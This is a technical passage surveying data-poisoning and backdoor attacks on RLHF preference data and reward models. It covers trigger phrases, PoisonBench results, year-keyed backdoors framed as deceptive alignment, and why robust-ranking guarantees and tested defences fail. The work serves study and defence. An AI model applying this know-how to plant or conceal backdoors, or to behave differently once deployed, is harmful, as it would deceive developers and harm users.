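Training on clean data also changes a model, so the right baseline is a model trained in the same way on clean data. Suppose a policy mentions a brand in 2% of its answers before preference training, 5% after clean training and 9% after poisoned training. The attack added 4 points of the 7-point rise, and clean training accounts for the other 3. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* put a clean model of each size through every stage of training. None of them showed the planted behaviour, which rules out the training procedure as its source. But the baseline can be well above zero. In the Best-of-Venom experiments, one clean reward model preferred the attacker's kind of reply 64.7% of the time.

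Stealth has to be measured separately, because an attack can reach its target and still cause obvious damage elsewhere. *Does On-Policy Distillation for Safety Pose Backdoor Risks?* (2026) gives a model the same harmful requests with and without the trigger, and reports the share of harmful answers in each case. If only the share with the trigger rises, the model has a backdoor, whereas a rise in both shares means it has become less safe in general.

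The experiments in *SAFER* show why an average of several scores isn't enough. The label flips aimed at safety lowered the safety score but left the chat score largely intact. Flips chosen by reward lowered both scores, and random flips barely changed either. Averaging the two scores would hide whether an attack damaged safety alone or chat as well.

### Margins and the trained policy

Accuracy depends only on the sign of each margin, but policy training also depends on its size. Razin and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning is slow when the reward model gives similar rewards to the responses a policy is likely to produce. They measure the spread with the reward variance,

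½ · the average of (r(x, y) − r(x, y′))²

where y and y′ are two responses that the policy generates for prompt x. This is half the average squared margin.

In one experiment, squeezing a perfectly accurate reward model's rewards together without changing their order reduced their variance to 0.11. The model then improved the policy more slowly than one with 66% accuracy and a variance of 0.63. Another reward model stood in for human judgment. The result suggests that a degradation attack could slow training without lowering accuracy. Researchers should put reward models on the same scale before comparing their variances, because doubling every reward quadruples the variance. In best-of-N sampling, a perfectly accurate reward model picks the best response however small its variance is.

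A test of the reward model can't replace a test of the policy. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 on its benchmark produced similarly good policies after PPO. But some of the top scorers barely improved a policy built from a different starting model. An attack could therefore lower a reward model's score by several points without harming the policy, or harm the policy while the score stays high. Rando and Tramèr needed about ten times as much poisoned data to change the policy as to change the reward model.

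The table gives suitable measures for each goal. Each should be compared with its value for a clean model trained in the same way.

| Goal | Ranking or reward model | Policy | Stealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering | Kendall's tau | – | – |
| Promotion | Places gained in a ranking, or F for a reward model | How often it produces the chosen response | Accuracy on pairs without the chosen option |
| Attribute | A, on pairs that differ in little else | How much of the attribute its answers contain | Accuracy on pairs with equal amounts of the attribute |
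| Trigger | B, and the size of the reversed margins | How often it misbehaves with the trigger | How often it misbehaves without the trigger |
| Degradation | Accuracy on each kind of prompt, and reward variance | Quality of its answers | – |

For a trigger goal, B can show a more complete reversal than accuracy does. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* tested a 7B reward model that Rando and Tramèr released, with 10% of its data poisoned. The trigger reversed 92.5% of the preferences that the model got right without it, whereas Rando and Tramèr had measured 27% accuracy on triggered prompts.

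### How PoisonBench scores an attack

*POISONBENCH* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested 22 language models with up to 32 billion parameters against two attacks on preference data. Both attacks use an ordinary question, "What do you think?", at the end of the prompt as the trigger.

The first attack, content injection, tries to make the model mention Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration when the trigger is present, so it combines an attribute goal with a trigger goal. If f is the share of answers that mention the chosen entity, the scores are

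attack success = f(poisoned model, with trigger) − f(clean model)

stealth = 1 − | f(poisoned model, without trigger) − f(clean model) |

The results below are multiplied by 100. The second attack, alignment deterioration, tries to make triggered answers less helpful, truthful or honest, or worse at following instructions. Its scores replace f with the average reward from ArmoRM, an open reward model, and success is the drop in that reward.

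Fu and colleagues poisoned 3% of HH-RLHF for content injection and 5% of UltraFeedback for alignment deterioration, then trained models with DPO. They trained clean models with the same settings for comparison. The table gives content injection results for five of the models, including those with the lowest and highest average success.

| Model | Tesla | Trump | Starbucks | Immigration | Average success | Average stealth |
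|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-1.5-9B | 0.4 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.67 | 99.4 |
| Llama-2-13B | 11.1 | 2.1 | 25.2 | 9.5 | 12.0 | 92.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.6 | 86.1 | 14.3 | 64.1 | 42.5 | 99.7 |
| Llama-2-7B | 4.3 | 95.9 | 94.9 | 72.4 | 66.9 | 97.9 |
| Qwen-1.5-14B | 64.8 | 82.9 | 97.5 | 82.3 | 81.9 | 99.3 |

Larger models were not consistently more resistant, and success sometimes varied as much between entities as between models. Success also depended on the trigger. For Llama-3-8B and Tesla, replacing the ordinary question with the word "SUDO" raised success from 5.6 to 96.6. Llama-3-8B was less vulnerable than Qwen-1.5-14B with the original question, but more vulnerable with a row of dots as the trigger (20.6 compared with 1.9). Because each score from this benchmark applies to a particular combination of model, entity and trigger, it can't establish how vulnerable a model is in general.

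Of the 22 average stealth scores, 19 are above 98, but a high score is easy to get when clean models almost never mention the entity. The clean Qwen-1.5-14B mentioned Tesla in 2 of 8,552 answers. The stealth score of 99.45 for Tesla means that the poisoned version did so in about 49 answers without the trigger, roughly 25 times as many. This increase barely affects the score because the score uses the difference between the two models' mention rates, not their ratio.

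The score also measures only the behaviour that the attack targets. In a test on 100 prompts with the trigger, GPT-4o-mini judged 58% of Qwen-1.5-14B's answers more helpful than the dataset's preferred response without the Trump attack, and 26% with it. An attacker who wanted users to trust the answers would see this drop as a drawback, but neither score includes it.

### Why multiplying the scores hides the result

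Fu and colleagues multiply the two averages to get an overall score. An attack with a success of 50 and perfect stealth scores 50, and so does one with a success of 62.5 and a stealth of 80. In the second attack, the poisoned model's behaviour without the trigger has shifted by 20 points, which a developer could well notice.

The product can be high for an attack whose trigger does nothing. Suppose a clean model never mentions Starbucks and a poisoned one mentions it in half of all answers, with or without the trigger. Success and stealth would both be 50, and their product would be 25, higher than the overall scores of 12 of the 22 models. The Starbucks attack on Llama-2-13B partly resembled this case, as the model mentioned Starbucks in about 25% of answers with the trigger and 16% without it. Subtracting the second rate from the first gives 9 points, the part of the effect that depends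 on the trigger.

For most of the models, stealth is so close to 100 that the product of success and stealth is almost the same as success alone, which makes the two easy to confuse. The paper's text gives the highest attack success as 81.34, but that is the product, and the success score was 81.90.

### Poison rates and unfamiliar triggers

To see how success depends on the amount of poison, Fu and colleagues varied the poison rate r from 0.01% to 5% and fitted straight lines to the logarithm of f. For Llama-3-8B and Tesla, the line is

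ln f = 143.37 · r − 7.41

Each percentage point of poison therefore multiplies mentions of Tesla by about 4.2. The researchers conclude that even a minimal amount of poison can substantially change a model's behaviour. At this rate, however, poisoning 0.5% of the data would raise mentions only from 0.06% of answers to 0.12%.

The lines also can't hold at every poison rate. The line for Llama-3-8B and Trump passes 100% of answers at a rate of 2.7%. The line for Qwen-1.5-14B and Tesla predicts mentions in about 6% of answers at a rate of 3%, but the figure in the main experiment was 65%. The relationship is at best a rough guide at low rates, and extrapolating from a few small experiments could give a badly wrong estimate for a larger attack.

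Some attacks also worked with triggers that were not in the training data. In one test, the poisoned prompts ended by giving the current year as 2024 or 2025, and the clean ones gave it as 2022 or 2023. Llama-3-8B's helpfulness score was 63 for 2020 and 2021, but 28 for 2026 and 32 for 2027. Version numbers had a similar but weaker effect on Llama-3-8B. Fu and colleagues describe these results as a proof of concept for deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training and differently once in use. But the data taught the model to behave differently for different years, so the test doesn't show that it would do so without that training.

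Paraphrases of an ordinary trigger worked less well. "What do you think?" reduced Llama-3-8B's helpfulness by 48 points, while six rewordings reduced it by between 2 and 19. A user could therefore set off part of the effect by accident, without typing the exact trigger, so a thorough test should include the original trigger, close variants and unrelated prompts.

### When another reward model is the judge

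Alignment deterioration has a further problem, because its scores depend on ArmoRM's judgment. Chouldechova and colleagues show how a judge's errors can create a difference where none exists. If an attack truly succeeds in a share α of cases, the expected success rate is

t · α + u · (1 − α)

where t is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and u is the share of failures that it counts as successes. Suppose the attack succeeds half the time on two models. On one, the judge has t = 0.90 and u = 0.30, so it reports 60%. On the other, it has t = 0.76 and u = 0.16, so it reports 46%. The judge is right 80% of the time on both. Knowing its overall accuracy isn't enough, and researchers should check its errors separately for each model and each kind of attack.

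ArmoRM may make errors of this kind. In the comparisons that Fu and colleagues used to attack helpfulness, the less helpful responses averaged 163 words and the more helpful ones 230. A model trained to prefer the less helpful responses might simply write shorter answers. If ArmoRM favours longer answers, as many reward models do, part of the measured drop could come from length. Its scores for these qualities are also predictions of the ratings in UltraFeedback, the dataset that the researchers poisoned. Asking people to rate a sample of the answers would provide an independent check.

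The size of the drop also depends on how good the clean model was. The attack on helpfulness lowered OLMo-1B's score from 41 to 10 and Llama-3-8B's from 64 to 16. Each model lost about three-quarters of its score, but Llama looks much more vulnerable if the drop is measured in points, because it lost 48 and OLMo lost 31.

### A learned preference that seldom appears in the text

A policy can learn an attacker's preference without often acting on it. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) studied poisoned data that developers have a reason to use because it also raises a model's benchmark score. In their main experiments, which used supervised fine-tuning, the attacks succeeded on 82% to 100% of new prompts containing the trigger.

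The next experiment used DPO on HH-RLHF with 10% of the comparisons poisoned. The trigger was any prompt about AI, and the attacker wanted answers that were negative about AI. The table compares each model before and after DPO.

| | Pythia-2.8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training pairs where the attacker's response is more probable | 6.5% → 98.7% | 1.3% → 99.6% |
| New prompts about AI that get a negative answer | 1% → 30% | 1% → 7% |
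| Helpfulness benchmark | 39.4% → 40.4% | 58.2% → 76.5% |

Judged by the first row, the attack was almost perfect. Judged by what Qwen2.5-7B wrote, it mostly failed.

Wu, Hong and colleagues suggest that this may be because DPO trains a model on the relative probabilities of two responses and doesn't directly make the preferred one likely. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) illustrates the problem with an example. Suppose a model gives responses A, B and C probabilities of 45%, 45% and 10%, and the training data rank A above B. After training, the probabilities could be 2%, 0.1% and 97.9%. The model is now 20 times as likely to write A as B, which matches that ranking, but it almost always writes C.

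The experiment doesn't establish how much of the gap comes from this cause. The first row uses training pairs and the second uses new prompts, so the models may have memorised the pairs without learning the general preference. Testing the models on ranking new pairs and on answering the training prompts would separate these explanations. Also, the baseline is the model before DPO, not one trained with DPO on clean data, so the poison may have contributed nothing to Qwen's 18-point gain in helpfulness. Each result comes from a single run.

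Even the near-perfect ranking is unusual. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) found that DPO rarely reversed which of two responses was more probable under the model. The poisoned pairs may have been easier to learn because they all favored the same preference. DPO can also make a planted preference appear in the text a model generates. In tests by Fu and colleagues, a Qwen2.5-7B model trained with only 3% poison mentioned Starbucks in 78% of triggered answers, though the same attack with Tesla reached only 4%.

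An attack's low success rate after one stage of training may rise in a later stage. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) used poisoned fine-tuning data to plant a behaviour that appeared in at most 0.2% of answers. Later reinforcement learning on clean data raised that rate to between 40% and 98% on prompts like those in training, and to between 13% and 30% on new ones.

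## What guarantees for robust item ranking assume

Measurement can show that an attack has worked, but developers would prefer a method that gives the right answer despite false comparisons. Researchers have designed such methods for ranking a fixed list and proved how much corruption they tolerate. The proofs depend on conditions that reward model data rarely meets, and they do not cover some attackers' goals at all.

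### Outvoting false records

Agarwal, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Rank Aggregation from Pairwise Comparisons in the Presence of Adversarial Corruptions*, consider an attacker who knows the true scores and all honest data, and who can add, delete or alter records. Each record gives the share of wins for each side across all comparisons between two items, and is either honest or corrupted as a whole. They write the Bradley–Terry model with a positive weight w = e^s for each item, so A beats B with probability w(A) / (w(A) + w(B)).

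One of their examples has five items with weights in the proportions 7, 14, 14, 14 and 21, and records for seven pairs. The attacker wants to promote items 1 and 2, and rewrites only the three records that compare one of them with one of the other three items. The rewritten records match new weights of 14, 28, 8, 8 and 12. The proportions within each group haven't changed, so the four honest records also fit the new weights exactly, and nothing in the data contradicts the new ranking. Item 2 is now first, and item 1, which was last, is second.

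The attack leaves no trace because the attacker controls every link between the two groups. Agarwal and colleagues prove that, with unlimited comparisons per pair, the true weights can be recovered if and only if, for every possible split of the items into two groups, most of the records linking the groups are honest. A few corrupted records can therefore break this condition in datasets with few links between groups. In two real datasets, they found splits where one corrupted record was enough.

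If the compared pairs are chosen at random, every split of the list has many pairs that cross it, and the condition becomes a limit for each item. Recovery is possible when the attacker corrupts less than a quarter of each item's records, and can fail above that. The limit is a quarter because about half of an item's records cross a split into equal halves, and a quarter of all its records is half of those.

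The algorithm uses loops of comparisons to find the false records. If A beats B with odds of 2 to 1 and B beats C with odds of 2 to 1, A should beat C with odds of 4 to 1. Multiplying the odds around the loop from A to B to C to A then gives 2 × 2 × 1/4 = 1. If an attacker changes the record between A and C to even odds, the product becomes 4, so at least one of the three records must be false. The algorithm gives every record a suspicion score, chosen so that the scores in each inconsistent short loop add up to at least 1 while the total for the records involving any one item stays small. It then deletes the records with the highest scores and ranks the items using the rest.

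The proof for this algorithm covers much less corruption than a quarter. For n items with an average of m opponents each, the limit is

log m / (125 · log n)

Even if every pair of models has a record, the guarantee allows only one corrupted record per model on a leaderboard of 130 models, or about 0.8% of each model's records. In experiments, the algorithm remained accurate well beyond the proven limit.

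When the number of comparisons per pair is limited, the guarantee bounds only the total error over all items, which protects better against an ordering goal than against a promotion goal. The weights sum to 1, so the average weight among 100 items is 0.01. A total error of 0.02 allows one item's weight to double from 0.01 to 0.02 while the other weights fall by a combined 0.01. Doubling the weight raises the item's score by about 0.7, more than twice the gap between first and twentieth place on Arena.

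### Filtering out malicious voters

An attacker with fake accounts seldom controls every vote on a pair. *Byzantine Spectral Ranking* (Datar, Rajkumar and Augustine, 2022) therefore allows both honest and malicious votes on every pair and instead limits the number of malicious voters. All honest voters share one set of Bradley–Terry scores. The malicious voters can coordinate, and they know those scores, the honest votes and the algorithm.

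For each item, a random group of voters compares it with the same set of opponents. Honest voters differ by chance, but their totals should cluster together. The algorithm adds up each voter's results in many ways, for example by counting wins over some opponents as positive and wins over the others as negative. If unusually many voters are far from the median on any of these totals, it removes them. RankCentrality, the method based on a walk from losers to winners, then ranks the items from the remaining votes. Some malicious voters may pass the filter, but only if they vote so much like honest ones that they do little harm.

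In theory, this works whenever malicious voters are a minority, and the error shrinks towards zero as the list grows. But the bound on the error is too loose to be useful for lists of realistic size. With 200 items, it limits the relative error to 269 at best, while giving every item the same weight without looking at any votes has a relative error below 1. The original thresholds would never remove a voter at that size, so the researchers made them stricter for their experiments. The algorithm then had about half the error of plain RankCentrality on 200 items against the attack that hurt it most. Without the filter, Kendall's tau fell to around zero when about 30% of voters reversed the true order.

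No algorithm can succeed if half the voters are malicious. Suppose half vote according to one set of scores and half according to another. The votes are the same whichever half is honest, so any ranking that fits one case is wrong in the other.

### Safeguards for public leaderboards

Neither method helps against strategic nomination or strategic prompting, because those attacks can work with honest votes. Fleisig and colleagues propose changing how leaderboards count votes. Their harmonic weighting first ranks the models by how many others they beat head to head, then multiplies the wins of the model in place r by

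(1 − β) + β/r

With β = 0.75, a win by the top model counts fully, and a win by the tenth counts about a third as much. This reduced the largest gain through nomination from 15 places to 8, but the average of each model's best gain rose slightly, from 2.74 to 2.81. With β = 1, that average rose to 4.39, and the ranking moved further from the ordinary one.

Fleisig and colleagues suggest countering strategic prompting by grouping similar prompts and giving each group equal weight, which limits the effect of submitting many questions in one language. They also outline, but did not test, a version of the Bradley–Terry model in which each extra comparison on similar prompts has less effect. To counter false votes, a site could require people to log in, flag voters whose choices always help the same model, and stop people from viewing many comparisons without voting. They acknowledge that an attack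 would still be hard to detect if it were spread across many users or mixed with sincere votes.

Giving groups of prompts equal weight when training a reward model could help an attacker who uses a trigger. Equal weights protect against an attacker who adds many false comparisons to a large group, but a trigger attacker targets only the few prompts that contain the trigger. If those prompts formed their own group, equal weighting would make the false comparisons count for more.

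### Conditions that reward-model data break

Both proofs define success as recovering the scores of the items on a fixed list. A reward model can score every response in its training data correctly and still score new responses incorrectly.

The proofs also require many honest comparisons around each item. In data like the safety set that Wu and colleagues attacked, a response appears in two comparisons on average. With only two comparisons, one flipped label corrupts half of them, so a limit of a quarter allows no flips. No comparisons link one prompt to another, so the condition on splits can't hold across prompts. The loop test fails because people usually judge each pair only once. A single win doesn't give usable odds, and even honest judgments can form a loop by chance.

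Filtering voters requires that honest voters differ only by chance, but annotators can honestly disagree about what is harmful. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Their backgrounds and attitudes explained little or none of the inconsistency, so a developer couldn't have screened them out in advance. A filter meant to catch attackers could therefore change what the reward model learns even when there are no attackers.

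### How an attribute attack stays under a per-item limit

Suppose every response appears in 20 comparisons, each judged once, and an attacker who favours long answers flips two of each response's 20. Then 10% of the comparisons involving any response are false, well below a quarter. Yet in the one-feature calculation, flipping 10% of the labels turned a preference for short answers into an equally strong preference for long ones.

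The proof by Agarwal and colleagues doesn't rule this out because it relies on repeated judgments of each pair. If thousands of people judged every pair, the honest records would all fit the same scores and the corrupted ones would stand out. With one judgment per pair, a false win for the longer answer looks like ordinary disagreement. If the longer answer wins 55% of the time, people may prefer long answers, or they may prefer short ones and an attacker has flipped 10% of the labels.

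A stricter limit weakens the attack but doesn't stop it. If honest annotators are indifferent to length, flipping 1% of the labels gives length a weight of ln(0.51/0.49), or 0.04. Best-of-N sampling will then choose the longer of two responses that are otherwise equal.

An attacker who can inject comparisons can write both responses in each new pair, without corrupting any comparison that involves an original response. The share of false comparisons around every original response is then zero, but the injected pairs still change the reward function's weight on length, which applies to all responses. In a fixed list, every injected comparison counts towards the limit on false comparisons for two of the listed items.

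### Why labels alone cannot expose a trigger

Rando and Tramèr poisoned 212 of about 42,500 comparisons. In a dataset of that size, 212 prompts might contain an unusual phrase, each with a label favouring the response that most people would normally reject. The argument against any defence that uses only these data has four steps.

1. In the first case, an attacker supplied all 212 comparisons, and honest annotators would have kept their usual preference despite the phrase.
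2. In the second case, there is no attacker, and people who use the phrase really want the opposite of what others want.
3. The prompts, responses and labels are identical in both cases, so any method that uses only these produces the same reward model.
4. Whichever response that reward model scores higher on a prompt with the phrase, it is right in one case and wrong in the other.

Choosing at random doesn't help, because a method that is right more than half the time in one case is wrong more than half the time in the other. The second case is also realistic, since a doctor and a patient may need different answers to the same question.

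This is the argument Datar and colleagues use for voters, applied to a single context. Their attacker needs half of all the voters, whereas a trigger attacker only needs to supply the comparisons that contain the trigger. Honest comparisons make up 99.5% of the dataset, but none of them contain the trigger, and collecting more ordinary comparisons doesn't change this.

A reward model can have a small average error and still be badly wrong on prompts that contain the trigger phrase. Suppose its margins are wrong by 4 on those prompts, which make up 0.5% of the total, and exactly right on all others. The root-mean-square error is then 4 · √0.005, or about 0.28, even though the preference may be reversed on every prompt with the phrase.

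In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) similarly conclude that every defence for image classifiers has to assume something about the clean data or the attack. They pasted hats onto training pictures of cats without changing any labels, and the classifier became more likely to label any picture with a hat as a cat. A standard image dataset already contains such a pattern without any attack. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can make a classifier trained on it label the whole picture "tennis ball".

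*Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) proves a related limit for classifiers that use each group's own data to decide how to treat that group. If n examples come from k groups, some attack with at most n/k added examples changes the result more than half the time. For 42,500 examples in 200 groups, that is at most 212 added examples. The attack can be smaller when the data is more varied. The theorem doesn't cover every learning method, and some groups were hard to attack in the paper's experiments.

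### Guarantees for reward functions

Theorists have also studied corrupted comparisons in RLHF directly. They replace the list of items with a list of features, so their guarantees can extend to new responses. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2024) gave the first such results, for an attacker who can change both the labels and the features of a share ε of the comparisons. Its method searches for the reward weights that best explain the most consistent 1 − ε of the data by alternately dropping the comparisons that fit worst and refitting the weights to the rest.

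Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025), in *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment*, proved tighter bounds for RLHF and DPO when the attacker can change only labels. If w* is the true list of weights and ŵ the fitted one, their bound has the form

|ŵ − w*| ≤ C · ε / (γ · ξ) + a term that shrinks with more data

Here C is a constant, and γ gets smaller as the possible rewards get larger. ξ measures how well the data cover the features. It is the average squared difference between the two responses in a pair, taken in the direction where they differ least. Collecting more data at the same poison rate does not change the first term.

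If responses differ in some attribute in only a share q of comparisons, and by at most one unit, then ξ is at most q and the first term of the bound is at least C · ε / (γ · q). The ratio ε/q also determined the attacker's power in the one-feature calculation. At a low poison rate, the bound can therefore be useful for length, which differs in most comparisons, but not for praise of a particular brand, which rarely appears.

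Suppose the attacker controls the labels on every comparison that contains the trigger. Then q is at most ε, so the ratio is at least 1 however small the attack is. Making the poison rate ten times smaller also makes the coverage ten times worse. If the trigger appears only in data the attacker injects, ξ is zero for the honest data and the theorem doesn't apply.

Dropping the comparisons that fit worst can help the attacker. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* illustrates this with a classifier trained on three groups of 20 examples, after an attacker added 30 false examples to one group. TRIM, a defence that discards poorly fitting examples, treated the genuine examples in that group as the attack and made the bias worse. Trimming a reward model's training data could have the same effect wherever false comparisons outnumber genuine ones.

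Newer work has kept most of these assumptions. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) extends the theory to several interacting agents but assumes linear rewards and a limited share of corrupted data. In *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, Ni and Lai (2026) study a system that learns from one new comparison per round while an attacker flips at most C labels. Their method gives less weight to comparisons whose features are still poorly understood, because a false label does the most damage there. In simulations with 20 flips over 6,000 rounds, this reduced total loss relative to the best policy from about 6,000 to about 3,600. An unprotected version sometimes lost less, but its error estimates became unreliable as the number of flips grew.

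Ni and Lai prove that the total extra loss the attack causes over all rounds grows at most in proportion to C. The policy could still fail on every one of C prompts containing a trigger. But if the trigger comes up far more often than the attacker can flip labels, honest feedback should eventually correct the policy. The possible damage is greater if the developer cares most about rare bad outcomes. The bound on the extra loss is 20 times as high when the goal is to improve the worst 5% of outcomes as when it is to improve the average.

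All of these theorems assume known, fixed features, so none covers a reward model that learns its features from the poisoned comparisons.

### What could tell the two cases apart

Honest labels on prompts with the trigger would show which response is better. If annotators pick the better response 75% of the time, it takes more than 424 honest comparisons to outvote 212 false ones. The developer needs far fewer if they know which labels to trust. With 20 trusted labels on similar pairs, the majority would favour the better response about 99% of the time. But the developer may not know which prompts to label. They can collect trusted labels on a topic such as hate speech, but they can't test every phrase that an attacker might have chosen as the trigger.

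A defender who sends each prompt to several annotators doesn't need to guess the trigger. In Rando and Tramèr's attack, the same person writes the prompt and chooses the response. Suppose three randomly chosen annotators judge every prompt and 5% of all annotators are malicious. Malicious annotators would then be the majority on only about 0.7% of prompts, whether or not the prompts contain a trigger. Honest annotators can judge the responses as usual without noticing the trigger. This triples the cost of labelling and fails if the attacker controls the whole labelling platform.

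Reward fitting can also use annotators' identities. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that a single dishonest annotator can do almost unlimited damage to an existing method by exaggerating a preference about a feature that nobody cares about. The paper's alternative estimates reward weights for each annotator separately and takes the median of each weight. If most annotators give a trigger no weight, the median is zero and the trigger has no effect. However, the guarantee requires every annotator's comparisons to cover all the features, and most annotators would never see a secret trigger. The median would also discard a legitimate preference that only a minority of annotators, such as doctors, know about.

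Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that if no annotator can gain by lying, then in the worst case the policy delivers at most 1/k of the best achievable average benefit, where k is the number of annotators. Their median method does better because it makes extra assumptions about the available policies and allows a small incentive to lie.

A developer can also decide in advance how far context may change a preference. In the earlier formula for a trigger, a · h(y) + b · t(x) · h(y), the trigger reverses the preference only if b has the opposite sign to a and a larger magnitude. Capping the magnitude of b below that of a prevents this reversal, but it also prevents legitimate ones, such as when a user asks for examples of bad answers. A narrower rule, that meaningless strings should never change a preference, would stop secret words from working as triggers, but not topics or ordinary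 sentences. Khaddaj and colleagues instead assume that the trigger is the feature whose examples change the model most. In preference data, an honest instruction that reverses the ranking could change the model just as much.

### Verdict for each goal

| Goal | Do the ranking guarantees carry over? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering, fixed list | Yes, under their conditions | Honest records or voters outnumber false ones |
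| Promotion, fixed list | Partly | They limit false votes, but a small total error can still move one item, and nomination and prompting need no false votes |
| Promotion, reward model | Mostly not | Each response has few comparisons, and most of its rivals don't exist yet |
| Attribute | No | Small changes around many responses add up in a shared weight |
| Trigger | No | The attacker can supply every comparison in the context that matters |
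| Degradation | Partly | Broad damage needs false labels on many kinds of prompt, where honest ones usually outnumber them |

When an attacker tries to promote a target under a reward model, feature-based theory offers some protection if honest comparisons cover the features that distinguish the target from its rivals. But an attacker who promotes an invented brand or a false claim can choose features that honest data don't cover.

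The theory is most useful when the attacker's goal is degradation, because such an attacker wants a large average error and the theorems limit that error. A low average error is less reassuring if the developer cares about a small class of prompts, such as requests for dangerous information.

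## Defences tested on poisoned reward models

The theorems on robust ranking and fixed features don't cover reward models that learn their own features, so developers depend on defences that work in experiments. Researchers have tested only a few of these defences on deliberately poisoned comparisons, mostly against attackers who promote one response or plant a trigger.

### Filtering comparisons and softening labels

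Wu and colleagues tried four defences from research on classifiers against their own attacks, which flip labels to promote or demote a single outcome.

Spectral outlier removal represents each comparison as a list of numbers, finds the direction in which the comparisons vary most, and discards the comparisons furthest out in that direction. High-loss removal trains a reward model, discards the comparisons it fits worst, and trains a new model on the rest. Meta-Sift repeatedly trains and tests models to select a subset of the data that looks clean. Wu and colleagues left Meta-Sift out of the language model test because it would have required too much computation with LLaMA-7B.

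ALIBI comes from privacy research. It adds random noise to every label, then uses Bayes' rule to turn the noisy label into a probability for each option. The reward model might then learn from "a 70% chance that A was preferred" instead of "A was preferred".

| Setting | Spectral and high-loss removal | ALIBI |
|---|---|---|
| Language model safety, 0.3% of labels flipped | No significant effect | No significant effect |
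| Product reviews, 10% flipped | Not particularly effective | Promotion success falls from 100% to about 60%, demotion to about 40% |
| Simulated robots | Little effect in most cases | Helps in Hopper and Walker2D, but not in Reacher |
| Atari games | High-loss removal helps about as much as ALIBI, spectral removal hardly at all | Limited effect |

Even the best result leaves the attack with a 60% success rate, which means the promoted outcome still ranks above more than half of its rivals. The attacks also weren't designed to get past these defences, and an attacker who knew which one the developer used might do better.

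Spectral removal suits poisoned examples that share some unusual feature, but here the attacker flips preferences without changing any text. Wu and colleagues put the preferred response first in each pair before looking for outliers, so a flip only swaps the order of two genuine responses. Many honest pairs also have the worse response first, because annotators often disagree. The direction in which the text varies most is more likely to reflect its topic than which response was preferred.

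High-loss removal has to separate the false labels from many honest ones that the model also fits badly. If a reward model misranks a quarter of 30,000 honest comparisons, 7,500 of them are candidates for removal. The attacker flipped about 90 labels, and the defence removed 1.5 times that number, or 135 comparisons. A real defender wouldn't know how many labels had been flipped. The false labels may also not have a high loss, because similar false labels reinforce each other in training. If the model has learned to give them a margin of 3 in the attacker's favour, each has a loss of 0.05, while an honest comparison that the model gets wrong by a margin of 1 has a loss of 1.31.

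ALIBI's privacy guarantee is that changing one label multiplies the probability of any training result by at most e^ε, where a smaller ε means more noise. For K labels, the limit is e^(Kε). With ε = 0.1, one flip can make a result at most 1.1 times as probable, but 90 flips can make it up to about 8,100 times as probable. The attacker flipped about 450 labels in the product reviews, so the guarantee can't explain why ALIBI helped there. The softened labels may have helped by making it harder for the reward model to fit a few comparisons near the target exactly.

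### Changing how the model learns

Fu and colleagues tested whether a different training method would weaken a trigger's effect. They poisoned the HH-RLHF dataset so that Llama-2-7B would give less helpful or more harmful answers when the trigger was present, then trained the model with DPO and four alternatives.

The trigger lowered the answers' scores by an average of 30.0 points with DPO and 28.6 points with rDPO, a version of DPO designed for noisy labels. rDPO assumes that every label is wrong with the same known probability e. For each comparison, it takes (1 − e) times the loss for the recorded label, subtracts e times the loss for the opposite label, and divides by 1 − 2e. This recovers the clean loss on average if the labels are flipped at random. But nearly all the comparisons with the trigger have false labels, and rDPO still treats each of those labels as probably right.

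IPO was the most resistant method. It aims for a fixed margin between two responses instead of continually increasing it. IPO reduced the drop to 22.7 points, which Fu and colleagues attribute partly to less overfitting. However, helpfulness without the trigger differed from the clean model's by 21 points with IPO and 12 with DPO, so ordinary users may have been worse off with IPO.

Baumgärtner and colleagues tested whether using a smaller reward model would weaken their attacks that reward praise or criticism of a named entity, since a smaller model might fail to learn a pattern found in only a few comparisons. On HH-RLHF, the smaller model preferred the attacker's negative replies to the dataset's preferred ones 54% of the time, down from 80%. The figure for positive replies fell only from 95% to 93%, and on SHP the average didn't fall.

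*Alignment Tampering* (2026) studied a reward model that had learned to favour responses containing the word "AI". In pairs written with and without the word, it scored the response with the word higher 76.9% of the time. The researchers then tried three methods for training more robust reward models, InfoRM, WARM and RRM. During best-of-N sampling, the models from all three methods still gave higher average rewards to responses with the word. WARM averages the weights of several reward models, which can cancel errors that differ between them but can't be expected to remove a preference that all of them learned from the same data.

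### Keeping reward data and fine-tuning data apart

Baumgärtner and colleagues concluded that filtering would not stop their attack, but they didn't test a filter. They had used a language model to rewrite good replies into poisoned ones, and they based their conclusion on the similarity between the two. Individual poisoned replies were indeed similar to the originals, but the poisoned replies were easier to distinguish as a group. On SHP, the KL divergence between the words in preferred and poisoned replies was 0.32, about three times the divergence between preferred and rejected replies.

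Counting names might also have raised suspicion. The 2,000 poisoned comparisons on HH-RLHF contained 2,500 replies that named the chosen entity, or about 2.7% of all replies in the dataset. Many of these replies answered unrelated questions, such as how to avoid wrinkles. The count would be less useful for an entity that people often discuss.

As a defence, they recommend taking the reward model's comparisons and the policy's fine-tuning data from different sources. Their evidence is the test in which a clean reward model rarely chose the poisoned policies' replies about the entity.

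The test only simulated the defence, because the policy never trained on the clean model's choices. The later policies had already trained on choices made by the poisoned reward model. The PPO experiments by Sanderson and colleagues suggest the same conclusion, since poisoning only one of the two stages had almost no effect there.

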